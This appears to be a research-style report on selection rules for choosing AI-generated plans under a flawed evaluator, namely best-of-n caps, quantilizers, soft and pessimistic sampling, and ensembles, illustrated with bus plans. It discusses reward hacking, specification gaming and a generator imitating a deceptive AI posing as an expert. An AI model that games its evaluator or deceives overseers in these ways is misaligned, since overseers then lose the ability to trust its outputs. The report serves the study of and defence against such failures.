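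Yano and colleagues set the cap from approval scores alone. As candidates arrive, their method fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher average as right answers and the other as wrong ones. If the lower group has the wider spread, the method estimates when the highest-scoring wrong answer will catch up with the highest-scoring right one, and stops there. With a reward model that was especially prone to failure, this improved accuracy only on the problems where having many candidates did harm, and it saved computing power.

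The method never stops before 32 candidates because its approximation is unreliable for small samples. It therefore can't help when the harm starts with the second candidate. It also assumes that better answers score higher on average, which is part of what the office wants to find out. With bus plans, the two groups might be new timetables and bus lanes. Gui and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, did not predict where a cap would help.

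### Retries and repeated rounds

A cap works only if it counts every attempt. If a committee looks at no more than ten plans at a time but keeps asking the office for more until it likes one, the total has no limit. Three rounds of 16 plans can be as selective as one round of 4,096 if the office trains the generator on the winners between rounds. The cap also doesn't count any selection that happened while developers were training the generator.

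In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a further problem with retrying. They let models retry until a program passed a limited set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. For any one problem, more attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Across many problems, programs that pass late are less likely to be correct than those that pass early, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the ones the model can't solve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematics. If only one attempt in N passes, the expected share of wrong answers among those that pass rises with N.

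An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Half of the office's tasks are easy, and 50% of the generator's plans for them are good. The other half are hard, and only 1% of the plans for them are good. The evaluator approves every good plan and 1% of the bad ones.

| Attempt on which a plan first passes | Share of these plans that are bad |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3% |
| 3rd | 8% |
| 5th | 19% |
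| 6th | 28% |
| 10th | 47% |

The evaluator is equally strict on every attempt. But by the tenth, nearly all the easy tasks already have an approved plan, and on the hard tasks an approved plan is about as likely to be bad as good.

The office can use such figures to set a cap based on how much harm a bad plan would do. If a bad plan does c times as much harm as a good plan does good, another attempt is worth making only while the share of bad plans among those passing is below 1/(1+c). With c = 4 the threshold is 20%, so in this example the office should stop after five attempts and leave the task to people.

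Stroebl and colleagues got similar numbers from real programs. They gave a correct program a positive score, a wrong program that passed a negative score, and giving up a score of zero. Even when computing power was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and heavily penalized errors it could be zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, so in many cases no number of retries could match a single attempt by a much stronger model.

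A system that acts in stages can consider more candidates in total than the cap allows for one decision, even without retries. In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, the limit of 75 candidates applied to each decision, and a run could include up to 40 decisions. As the number of candidates per decision grew, so did the number of runs in which the verifier missed at least two unsafe choices. An office that approves a project in stages would need to limit the risk of the whole project, and lowering the cap at each stage is only one way to do that.

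### Good plans that a cap excludes

The formula for rare defects also applies to rare good plans. If one plan in 1,000 contains an excellent idea, the office has a 1% chance of seeing such a plan among 10 candidates, 9.5% among 100 and 63% among 1,000. A cap excludes excellent plans and deceptively bad ones at the same rate, so it helps only if the evaluator gives top scores to the bad ones too often.

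Good answers are often rare in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and on many of the problems only a small fraction were correct. If accuracy keeps rising with the number of candidates, as it did on some of the problems that Yano and colleagues tested, any cap loses some correct answers.

A single cap can be too high for some tasks and too low for others. When Khattar and colleagues' verifier misplaced objects, the robot completed a task that involved handing over a soda in five of ten runs with 5 candidates and one of ten with 75. The researchers singled out this task because it showed a decline. Across all 60 cases, 75 candidates gave more safe completions than one candidate did, so a cap low enough for the soda task might have lost some of the gains on other tasks.

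The right cap can be hard to find even within one group of tasks. On a set of obstacle-avoidance tasks where the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 34% with 30 candidates to 14% with 50, then partly recovered with 75. With so few runs, the recovery may be chance. If it is real, an office that stops raising the cap when quality first declines could choose the wrong cap, because that rule is reliable only when quality has a single peak.

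## What does quantilizing guarantee?

A quantilizer limits how much selection can favour any one plan, whatever mistakes the evaluator makes. It picks at random from the plans that scored well, because the evaluator may have badly misjudged the top-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 paper for AAAI's workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society.

To quantilize with q = 1%, the office ranks everything the generator might write by approval score, keeps the top 1% of the base distribution and draws one plan from it at random. If the generator writes one of these plans twice as often as another, the quantilizer is twice as likely to pick it. With q = 100%, the office takes the generator's first plan. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan the generator could write.

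LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An approval filter makes a quantilizer easier to build, because the generator already supplies a base distribution to sample from.

### The bound on harm

Let D(a) be the probability that the generator writes plan a in a single attempt, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer gives zero probability to plans outside the top fraction q and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so that they add up to one. A plan that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability. For every plan, therefore,

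P(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm plan a would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ P(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·h(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a single random plan.

Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous and would lose €1 billion. A random plan has an expected loss of €1,000. With q = 1%, the chance of picking a disastrous plan is at most 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is at most €100,000. Both limits hold even if the evaluator gives the disastrous plans its highest score and the office doesn't know what is wrong with them.

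A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, training made a one-in-a-million output appear 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = 92%, so it would raise that output's probability to at most 1.1 in a million.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. If no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the top plans as much probability as the limit allows. A rule that exceeds the limit for even one plan loses the guarantee, because all the harm might come from that plan.

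### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the approval score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the evaluator never underrates a plan, and overrates plans by k points on average over the base distribution. Then the chosen plan's expected true quality is at least the average score in the top fraction q, minus k/q. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and k = 0.5.

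| q | Average approval score | Guaranteed average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| 10% | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| 5% | 80.6 | 70.6 |
| 1% | 86.7 | 36.7 |

An office that tracked only the approval score would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* warns that increasing the risk is tempting because it appears to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also raises the problem of how to estimate the expected error, here k. Rare disasters may account for most of k, and a check of 500 plans would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster.

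The guarantee also changes if plans can be better than they look. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true quality into the score and a hidden part, which may be good or bad. If hidden benefits have a limit but hidden harms don't, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, taking either the highest-scoring plan or a random one has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only taking a random plan has any guarantee.

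When hidden benefits can reach c points, Carey's bound subtracts a further (1/q − 1)·c. For example, each plan in the lower 99% might have a hidden benefit of 1 point, while each plan in the top 1% has a hidden harm of 99 points. The evaluator's errors then average zero over the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 1% always chooses a plan that is 99 points worse than its score. Random plans are acceptable on average only because many small benefits offset the few large harms, and the quantilizer discards the plans with those benefits.

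### The same bound with best-of-n

Capping the number of candidates at n gives the same worst-case bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n. Best-of-20, for example, has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 5%.

| | Best-of-20 | Quantilizer, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected harm, as a multiple of the base level | 20 | 20 |
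| Mean quantile of the chosen plan | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Average score, in standard deviations above the mean (normal scores) | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| Choices from the top 5% of scores | 64% | 100% |
| Choices from the top 0.1% of scores | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The quantilizer gets higher scores because it makes every plan in the top 5% twenty times as likely, while best-of-20 reaches that factor only at the very top of the ranking. Best-of-n is in effect a quantilizer with a random q, because once the second-highest score is fixed, the winner is a random draw from the part of the base distribution that scores above it. With 20 candidates, that part averages 9.5% of the distribution but varies from one set of candidates to the next.

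For a given generator, the evaluator affects the results of both rules only through Q(u), the average quality of plans at score quantile u, which Gui and colleagues use for best-of-n. A quantilizer's expected quality is the unweighted average of Q over the top fraction q. In the earlier example, the evaluator ranks plans perfectly except that it gives the top 1% of its scores to worthless plans, and every other plan's quality equals its score quantile.

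| Limit on expected harm (multiple of base) | Quality with best-of-n | Quality with a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

With q = 1%, the quantilizer always picks a worthless plan, while best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. Both results are within the bound, because 1% of the base distribution is worthless and the bound allows a hundredfold increase, to 100%. With the best settings for each, the quantilizer does better, reaching 0.86 at q = 14%, compared with 0.81 for best-of-n with 9 or 10 candidates. But an office could choose those settings only if it knew where the flaw begins.

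In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen output is truly better than a random one from the generator. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure. They also propose a variant that penalises the selection rule for making outputs much more likely than the generator does, and prove that the variant's performance doesn't decline as n grows.

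Suppose the evaluator puts a share ε of random pairs of plans in the wrong order. A quantilizer picks a plan at random from the fraction q that the evaluator ranks highest. According to the evaluator, that plan beats a random one with probability 1 − q/2. Ordering errors are at most 1/q times as common in pairs that include the chosen plan as in random pairs, so its true win rate is at least 1 − q/2 − ε/q. If ε is 2%, the best choice is q = 20%, which guarantees a win rate of 80%. The same reasoning guarantees at most 74% for best-of-n. If ε is 12.5%, the quantilizer's best guarantee is 50%, no better than a random plan. Win rate also ignores how bad the losing plans are, so a disastrous plan counts the same as one that is slightly worse than the random plan.

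### Drawing M plans and picking from the top k

Nobody can rank every plan a generator might write. In practice, the office can draw M plans and pick one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each draft has probability D(a) of being plan a, and the office picks any given draft with probability at most 1/k. Adding up over the M drafts gives

P(a) ≤ (M/k)·D(a).

The bound depends only on the ratio M/k, so the office can draw more plans without weakening the bound as long as k grows in proportion. Best-of-n is the case where k = 1. In the table, M/k is always 20.

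| Plans drawn (M) | Size of the shortlist (k) | Mean quantile of the chosen plan | Choices from the top 5% of the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.952 | 64% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.963 | 74% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.973 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.975 | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred drafts. The last two columns assume independent drafts, but the bound doesn't, so it still holds if the generator writes many near-identical plans.

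The final choice has to be random. If the office draws 200 plans and lets its director pick a favourite from the top ten, the limit rises from 20 times the base level to 200 times. Rejecting the random pick and starting again also raises the limit.

A committee that asks for new drafts until one scores at least 80 is already quantilizing, with q equal to the pass rate. If one draft in 1,000 passes on a given task, the limit on expected harm is 1,000 times the expected harm of an unselected draft. A committee that wants the same guarantee on every task should fix the fraction it accepts and let the passing score vary.

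### Whether the base distribution is safe

Quantilizing limits expected harm to a multiple of the generator's base level of harm, so a more harmful generator means a weaker guarantee. If one in 1,000 of the generator's plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% may pick a disastrous plan up to 10% of the time.

Taylor's example of a base distribution weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing, prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model might still write as someone who is less good than they believe. Asking for an exceptionally capable person makes the plans more useful but also more dangerous. The 1/q bound doesn't cover this added risk, because changing the prompt changes the base distribution. The post also warns that the rarest samples might come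 from the model playing a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant expert.

Training for approval can make a safe base unsafe. Suppose training raises the share of plans with a hidden fault from one in a million to 1%, because plans with the fault win more approval. A quantilizer with q = 1% may then pick a faulty plan every time, even though the office hasn't changed its selection rule. The office could use the generator from before this training, but would lose any real improvements the training made.

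The bound also limits how often a quantilizer picks good plans. If one plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one at most once in 10,000 choices. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it requires many samples for a small gain. With q = 1%, the office needs at least 100 drafts to get 6.6 bits of selection.

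A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate a safe distribution, on tasks that don't need much filtering, but aren't meant to be safer than the generator itself. Writing a bus timetable is one such task, since a good plan by an ordinary planner would be enough. An unsolved scientific problem would need more filtering, because even the best of a hundred plans by an ordinary expert might still fail.

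### Mistakes that are common in the base distribution

A quantilizer gives little protection from mistakes that are common and convincing, because most of the top plans it chooses from at random can share the same mistake. In the earlier example, plans based on the false claim that slow drivers made the buses late were 12.5% of all plans but 60% of the top 5%. A quantilizer with q = 5% therefore picks one of them 60% of the time, compared with 42% for best-of-20, which has the same bound on harm.

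*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for agents that act over many steps. If one location gives a falsely high reward and many routes lead to it, most of the highest-scoring strategies may end there. Choosing at random among those strategies only varies the route. The paper proposes choosing among strategies that get their rewards from different places, though it describes the general version of this method as unsuitable for practical use. The transport office could apply the idea by grouping plans by the source of their predicted savings, then picking a group at random.

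Limiting harm also doesn't ensure that the chosen plan is useful. Khattar and colleagues had a robot place a frying pan using a verifier that misjudged the positions of objects. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the average score the verifier gave from 0.119 to 0.196, but the robot almost never completed the task. With an accurate verifier, its success rate reached 100%. A quantilizer would have used the same faulty ranking, so sampling from more of the top-ranked actions would probably have helped little.

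### Many decisions

The guarantee can become very weak when an office quantilizes many decisions separately. If each decision causes harm on its own, the total harm is still at most 1/q times the base total. But some harms come from a combination of decisions, and for T decisions the limit on those harms is (1/q)ᵀ times their base level.

Suppose a project has ten stages, and at each stage one in ten of the generator's plans saves money by cutting maintenance. The network can survive any one of these cuts but not all ten. If plans were chosen at random, all ten cuts would happen together in one project in ten billion. But if the evaluator favours these savings enough that the plans with cuts fill the top tenth of scores at every stage, a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses one of them at every stage, and the network fails.

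The office could avoid this by having the generator write complete ten-stage plans and quantilizing once over those plans. The chance of all ten cuts would then be at most one in a billion. But the office would have to commit to all ten stages at the start, which conflicts with Drexler's advice to proceed in small steps and revise the plan as results come in.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizer in a simulated world of 25 tiles. The world had one, two or four good tiles, which each gave a reward of 0.9 per step. A faulty tile appeared to give 1 but actually gave 0, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizer picked at random among tiles whose apparent reward was above a threshold. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

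| Good tiles | Ordinary learning agent | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agent spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizer did much better, especially when good tiles outnumbered the faulty one. Choosing evenly among the good and faulty tiles would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 at any of the three thresholds. The much lower results with one good tile and a higher threshold therefore probably come from how the agent learned rather than from the selection rule.

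Their theory also relies on there being many good options. Suppose 0.1% of states have a false reward, and for any level x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of states have a true reward below x. At least 3.2% of states then meet a threshold of 0.968, so the chance of picking a false one from among them is at most 3.2%. The average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of a possible 1. If only a few states were good, the false ones could make up most of those above the threshold.

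Carey's experiments used recordings of people playing three simple video games. In each game, the agent received a flawed measure of success. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the measure was how far it leaned. The quantilizers learned to imitate the recordings that scored highest on the flawed measure. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the recordings and agents that maximised the measure.

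The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than it in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed the quantilizer's performance. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these agents learned an approximation from limited data. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

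## Do softer or more cautious selection rules work better?

A quantilizer treats all plans above its cut-off alike, so it ignores any useful information in their scores. Several newer rules use those scores but limit how much one high score can count. In experiments, these rules help most when the evaluator is weak, and plain best-of-n does about as well when the evaluator is good.

### Soft best-of-n

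Soft best-of-n brought modest gains in the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues. It picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so it approaches best-of-n as λ grows. The table applies it to three of the bus plans from the earlier example.

| Plan | Approval score | True quality | Chance of selection, λ = 0.05 | Chance of selection, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
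| B: a new timetable | 76 | 64 | 48% | 84% |
| A: bus lanes | 66 | 70 | 29% | 11% |
| D: priority at traffic lights | 61 | 55 | 23% | 4% |

The expected true quality is 63.7 with λ = 0.05 and 64.3 with λ = 0.2. Best-of-n would pick plan B every time and get 64. The gain is small because the probability taken from overrated plan B goes to plan D as well as plan A.

For a fixed set of candidates, raising λ improves the expected quality as long as quality and score have a positive covariance when each candidate is weighted by its current chance of selection. Khalaf and colleagues use a version of this condition to extend HedgeTune to soft best-of-n, looking for the λ at which the covariance reaches zero.

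A fixed λ also limits selection pressure, however many candidates the office draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence never exceeds λ times the range of the scores. On a 100-point scale with λ = 0.05, the limit is 5 nats, and no plan can become more than e⁵, or 148, times as likely as in a single draw. With λ = 0.2, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, so in practice only the number of candidates limits the pressure.

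Soft selection gives little protection from one very large error. If the evaluator had scored plan B at 96, the rule with λ = 0.2 would pick it 99.7% of the time.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made true quality fall as the evaluator's score rose within the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. In their runs with small trained reward models, a well-chosen λ also avoided the decline in quality. Where quality fell from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the evaluator.

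Aminian and colleagues compared a strong reward model with a weak one, using a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and soft selection reduced the fall. In their theory, plain best-of-n is the better choice when the evaluator makes no errors.

### A random number of candidates

The rule that gives the office the highest average score for a given KL divergence multiplies each plan's base probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. Nobody can do this exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every plan the generator might write. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft best-of-n approaches this rule as n grows, and that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

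Khalaf and colleagues propose a simpler approximation called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Averaging the best-of-n density over the possible values of n gives the density of the winner's quantile:

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)).

Using Best-of-Poisson with μ = 19, the office draws 20 candidates on average. The winner's mean quantile is 0.950 and the KL divergence is 2.00 nats, compared with 0.952 and 2.05 nats for best-of-20. When quantiles replace the scores, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence stays within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal rule with the same average score.

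Ordinary best-of-20 is already within about 0.001 nats of that ideal, so little improvement is possible at this size. The gap is larger when n is very small, and best-of-2 uses about 0.02 nats more than it needs to. Best-of-Poisson also lets the office adjust the selection pressure continuously, rather than by adding or removing whole candidates.

Neither advantage protects true quality, because the ideal concerns only the approval score. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, true quality under Best-of-Poisson rose and then collapsed as μ grew, much as it did under best-of-n. The office would have to tune μ just as it would tune a cap.

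### Limiting the weight of a high score

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to keep large errors from dominating. It gives each plan a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

weight = max(0, (score − c)/β).

The office chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cut-off c so that the weights average one. A plan with a weight of 3 should be three times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. A larger β lowers the cut-off and spreads the choice over more plans.

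Suppose the office's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a maximum of 100. With β = 5, the cut-off is about 58. A plan that scores 100 gets a weight of 8.4, so no plan can become more than 8.4 times as likely, however badly the evaluator misjudges it.

The algorithm then uses rejection sampling:

1. It draws n plans and uses their scores to estimate the cut-off.
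2. It goes through the plans one at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the maximum weight, here 8.4.
3. It returns the first plan it accepts.

When the algorithm considers a plan with a score of 76, it has a 43% chance of accepting it. The chance is 19% for a score of 66 and zero for scores below 58. On average the algorithm accepts about one plan in eight, so it usually stops long before it reaches the end of a large set of candidates. With 100 candidates, the chance that it rejects them all is about three in a million.

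This is why performance doesn't keep falling as n grows. A larger n makes the estimate of the cut-off more accurate and reduces the chance that no plan is accepted, but it doesn't make the rule choose higher-ranked plans. However, the average score is lower than with best-of-8 (about 71.5 versus 74.2 in this example).

The guarantee also stops depending on n once n is large enough. If ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error and C is the coverage coefficient, the shortfall from the target is at most, up to constant factors,

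ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C balances them, but the office would have to know both ε and C. The guarantee also sets only a minimum, and Huang and colleagues note that performance that starts above it can fall as n grows, though not below it.

The rule was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini generating up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

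| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, the cautious rule prevented a loss, but its 0.9% gain is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did as well as the cautious rule or slightly better. The comparison favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues report its best β for each case but keep best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat InferenceTimePessimism in these experiments, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer samples.

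### A rule for win rate

Sriraman and Block prove that their variant of best-of-n, which penalises making any plan more than M times as likely as the generator makes it, is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The office can therefore approximate it by drawing n plans and picking one at random from the n/M with the highest scores.

Their guarantee concerns win rate, the chance of beating a random plan. If the evaluator puts 1% of random pairs in the wrong order, the bound on the resulting loss for best-of-n is proportional to n × 1%, ignoring a logarithm, so it keeps growing as more plans are drawn. For the variant, the bound is proportional to M × 1%, however many plans are drawn. Drawing more plans only reduces a separate sampling error of at most about 1/n.

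The office still has to choose M, and setting it too high causes the same errors as setting n too high. Sriraman and Block expect well-tuned best-of-n to remain the usual choice when no guarantee is needed as n grows. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism loses far more win rate than their variant, even with the best β.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

These rules limit the weight of all high scores, whether or not those scores are likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead use a method they call caution, which lowers the scores of candidates that are out of distribution for the reward model.

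A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers before scoring it. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict those numbers for typical answers, which the generator produces from a set of training questions. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so the method uses its prediction error as a penalty on each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest penalised score. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, but training the network requires no labelled answers.

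The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates per question. The reward model was OASST, the weakest in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and the second network was trained only on GSM8K questions.

| Test | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone | Score alone, at its best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
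| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% | 17.3% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and gave a slightly better result than best-of-n with an ideal cap. On the two harder tests, an ideal cap would have beaten the combination of score and penalty. The penalty alone did better still, so including the reward model's score made the choice worse.

Part of the gain may come from recognising the requested answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the requested format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A preference for familiar answers works well on school mathematics, where correct solutions tend to look alike.

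The design of the second network mattered too. When Yu and colleagues trained it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internals, accuracy with 512 candidates never rose above 74.9%. The networks that predicted most accurately gave somewhat worse results, probably because they were accurate on unusual answers too.

The penalty can count against an excellent plan, since such a plan may be unusual. Like a quantilizer, it also does little to filter out common mistakes, because plans that contain them look familiar.

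Regularized best-of-n is an earlier method of the same kind. Ichihara and colleagues describe three versions, each of which subtracts a penalty from the score:

- **Likelihood.** One version penalises plans that the generator was unlikely to write, so it needs the generator's probability for each plan. Long plans have lower probabilities than short ones, which puts them at a disadvantage.
- **Similarity.** Another penalises plans whose text differs from the other candidates. It needs no probabilities, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of n.
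- **Length.** The simplest uses only sentence length, and it matched or beat the other two in their experiments.

They interpret such penalties as a way to prepare for the worst case within a limited range of evaluator errors. This approach can fail when the evidence supports conflicting scoring rules. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which every candidate scores zero under at least one plausible scoring rule. The cautious rule judges each candidate by its lowest plausible score, so all of them tie at zero and the rule provides no basis for choosing the good one.

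### Adapting to the highest scores

The right amount of caution may differ from task to task. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a rule that moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the straight-line weights of InferenceTimePessimism. With scores from 0 to 1, each candidate's weight is

[1 + (α − 1)·score/t]^(1/(α−1)),

where t sets the strength of selection. As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With t = 0.1, a plan scoring 0.9 is 20 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.6 under exponential weights, 1.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.4 times as likely at α = 2.

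The rule sets α separately for each prompt, based on how closely the top scores cluster near the maximum. If many candidates score near the maximum, it raises α and selects cautiously. If high scores are rare, it lowers α and favours them strongly. Hsu and colleagues call the clustered case "heavy-tailed", but they mean the scores, not the error.

Best-of-Tails was compared with three other selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually performed worse, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline.

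However, the rule uses only the scores and cannot detect errors in them. Suppose one bus plan in 1,000 scores 95 because of a misplaced decimal point, and the others score far lower. High scores are then rare, so the rule may shift towards the exponential weights that favour the faulty plan. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be wrong when the scores form separate groups, as they might if timetables and bus lanes score differently. The rule also adds settings that need testing.

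### Using the rules with human evaluators

A transport committee may be able to rank plans but not say how much better one is than another, or it may only be able to approve or reject them. The table shows how each rule could work with either kind of evaluator.

| Rule | What the office must supply | Rankings only | Yes/no approval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | λ | Yes, with quantiles in place of scores | Makes each approved plan e^λ times as likely as a rejected one |
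| Best-of-Poisson | μ | Yes | Yes, with random choice among approved plans |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β and the top of the score scale | No, the weights depend on gaps between scores | Picks a random approved plan if β is no larger than the approval rate |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | M | Yes | Can't separate the best approved plans from the rest |
| Caution | Reward-model internals, typical answers and a penalty weight | Only as a screen before ranking | Only as a screen before approval |
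| Best-of-Tails | Several settings and detailed scores | No | No |
| Regularized best-of-n | A penalty weight, plus plan likelihoods or a similarity measure for two versions | No, the penalty needs a numerical score | Unlikely to work well |

To use caution as a screen, the office would discard the least familiar plans before the committee sees them. It can't read familiarity from a human evaluator's internals, so it would have to measure it with a separate model. Nobody has shown that this works for plans.

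Tuning β or λ is harder than collecting scores. Huang and colleagues chose β, and Khalaf and colleagues chose λ, using answers whose true quality they could measure. An office with enough completed plans to tune these settings could use the same results to choose a cap on n for best-of-n, and capped best-of-n may do nearly as well.

If the committee can only compare two plans at a time, its preferences may go in circles, with plan A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes Best-of-Nash for evaluators that supply comparisons instead of scores. The method estimates how often each candidate would beat each of the others, then picks one at random, with probabilities chosen so that no single candidate is expected to beat the mixture. Forty plans form 780 pairs, so a committee would probably need a model to predict most of the comparisons. The proven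 limit on the method's loss grows with the errors in those comparisons, so the method still depends on a good evaluator.

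## Do several evaluators and disagreement penalties help?

Selection rules for a single evaluator can limit the damage from its mistakes, but they don't add another evaluator's score. If several evaluators score each of the transport office's plans, the others may catch a mistake that one of them makes. How much this helps depends mainly on whether they make different mistakes.

### Three ways to combine scores

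Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. An office can average the evaluators' scores, take the lowest score, or subtract a disagreement penalty from the average:

average score − λ × variance of the scores.

The office chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty. Variance is in squared points, so a suitable λ depends on the scale of the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores. The table applies the rules to three of the bus plans, with invented scores from three evaluators.

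| Plan | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: a new timetable | 64 | 90, 84, 54 | 76 | 54 | 60.3 |
| A: bus lanes | 70 | 68, 66, 64 | 66 | 64 | 64.4 |
| D: priority at traffic lights | 55 | 66, 61, 56 | 61 | 56 | 56.9 |

The average still picks the overrated timetable. Both cautious rules pick the bus lanes, because one evaluator saw a problem with the timetable.

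Taking the lowest score works only if the evaluators use the same scale. If one scores everything 20 points lower, its score will nearly always be the lowest and the others will hardly matter. Reward models have this problem because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

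When evaluators can only approve or reject, taking the lowest score means requiring unanimous approval. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked a weaker judge against a stricter standard that required unanimity among three leading models from different companies.

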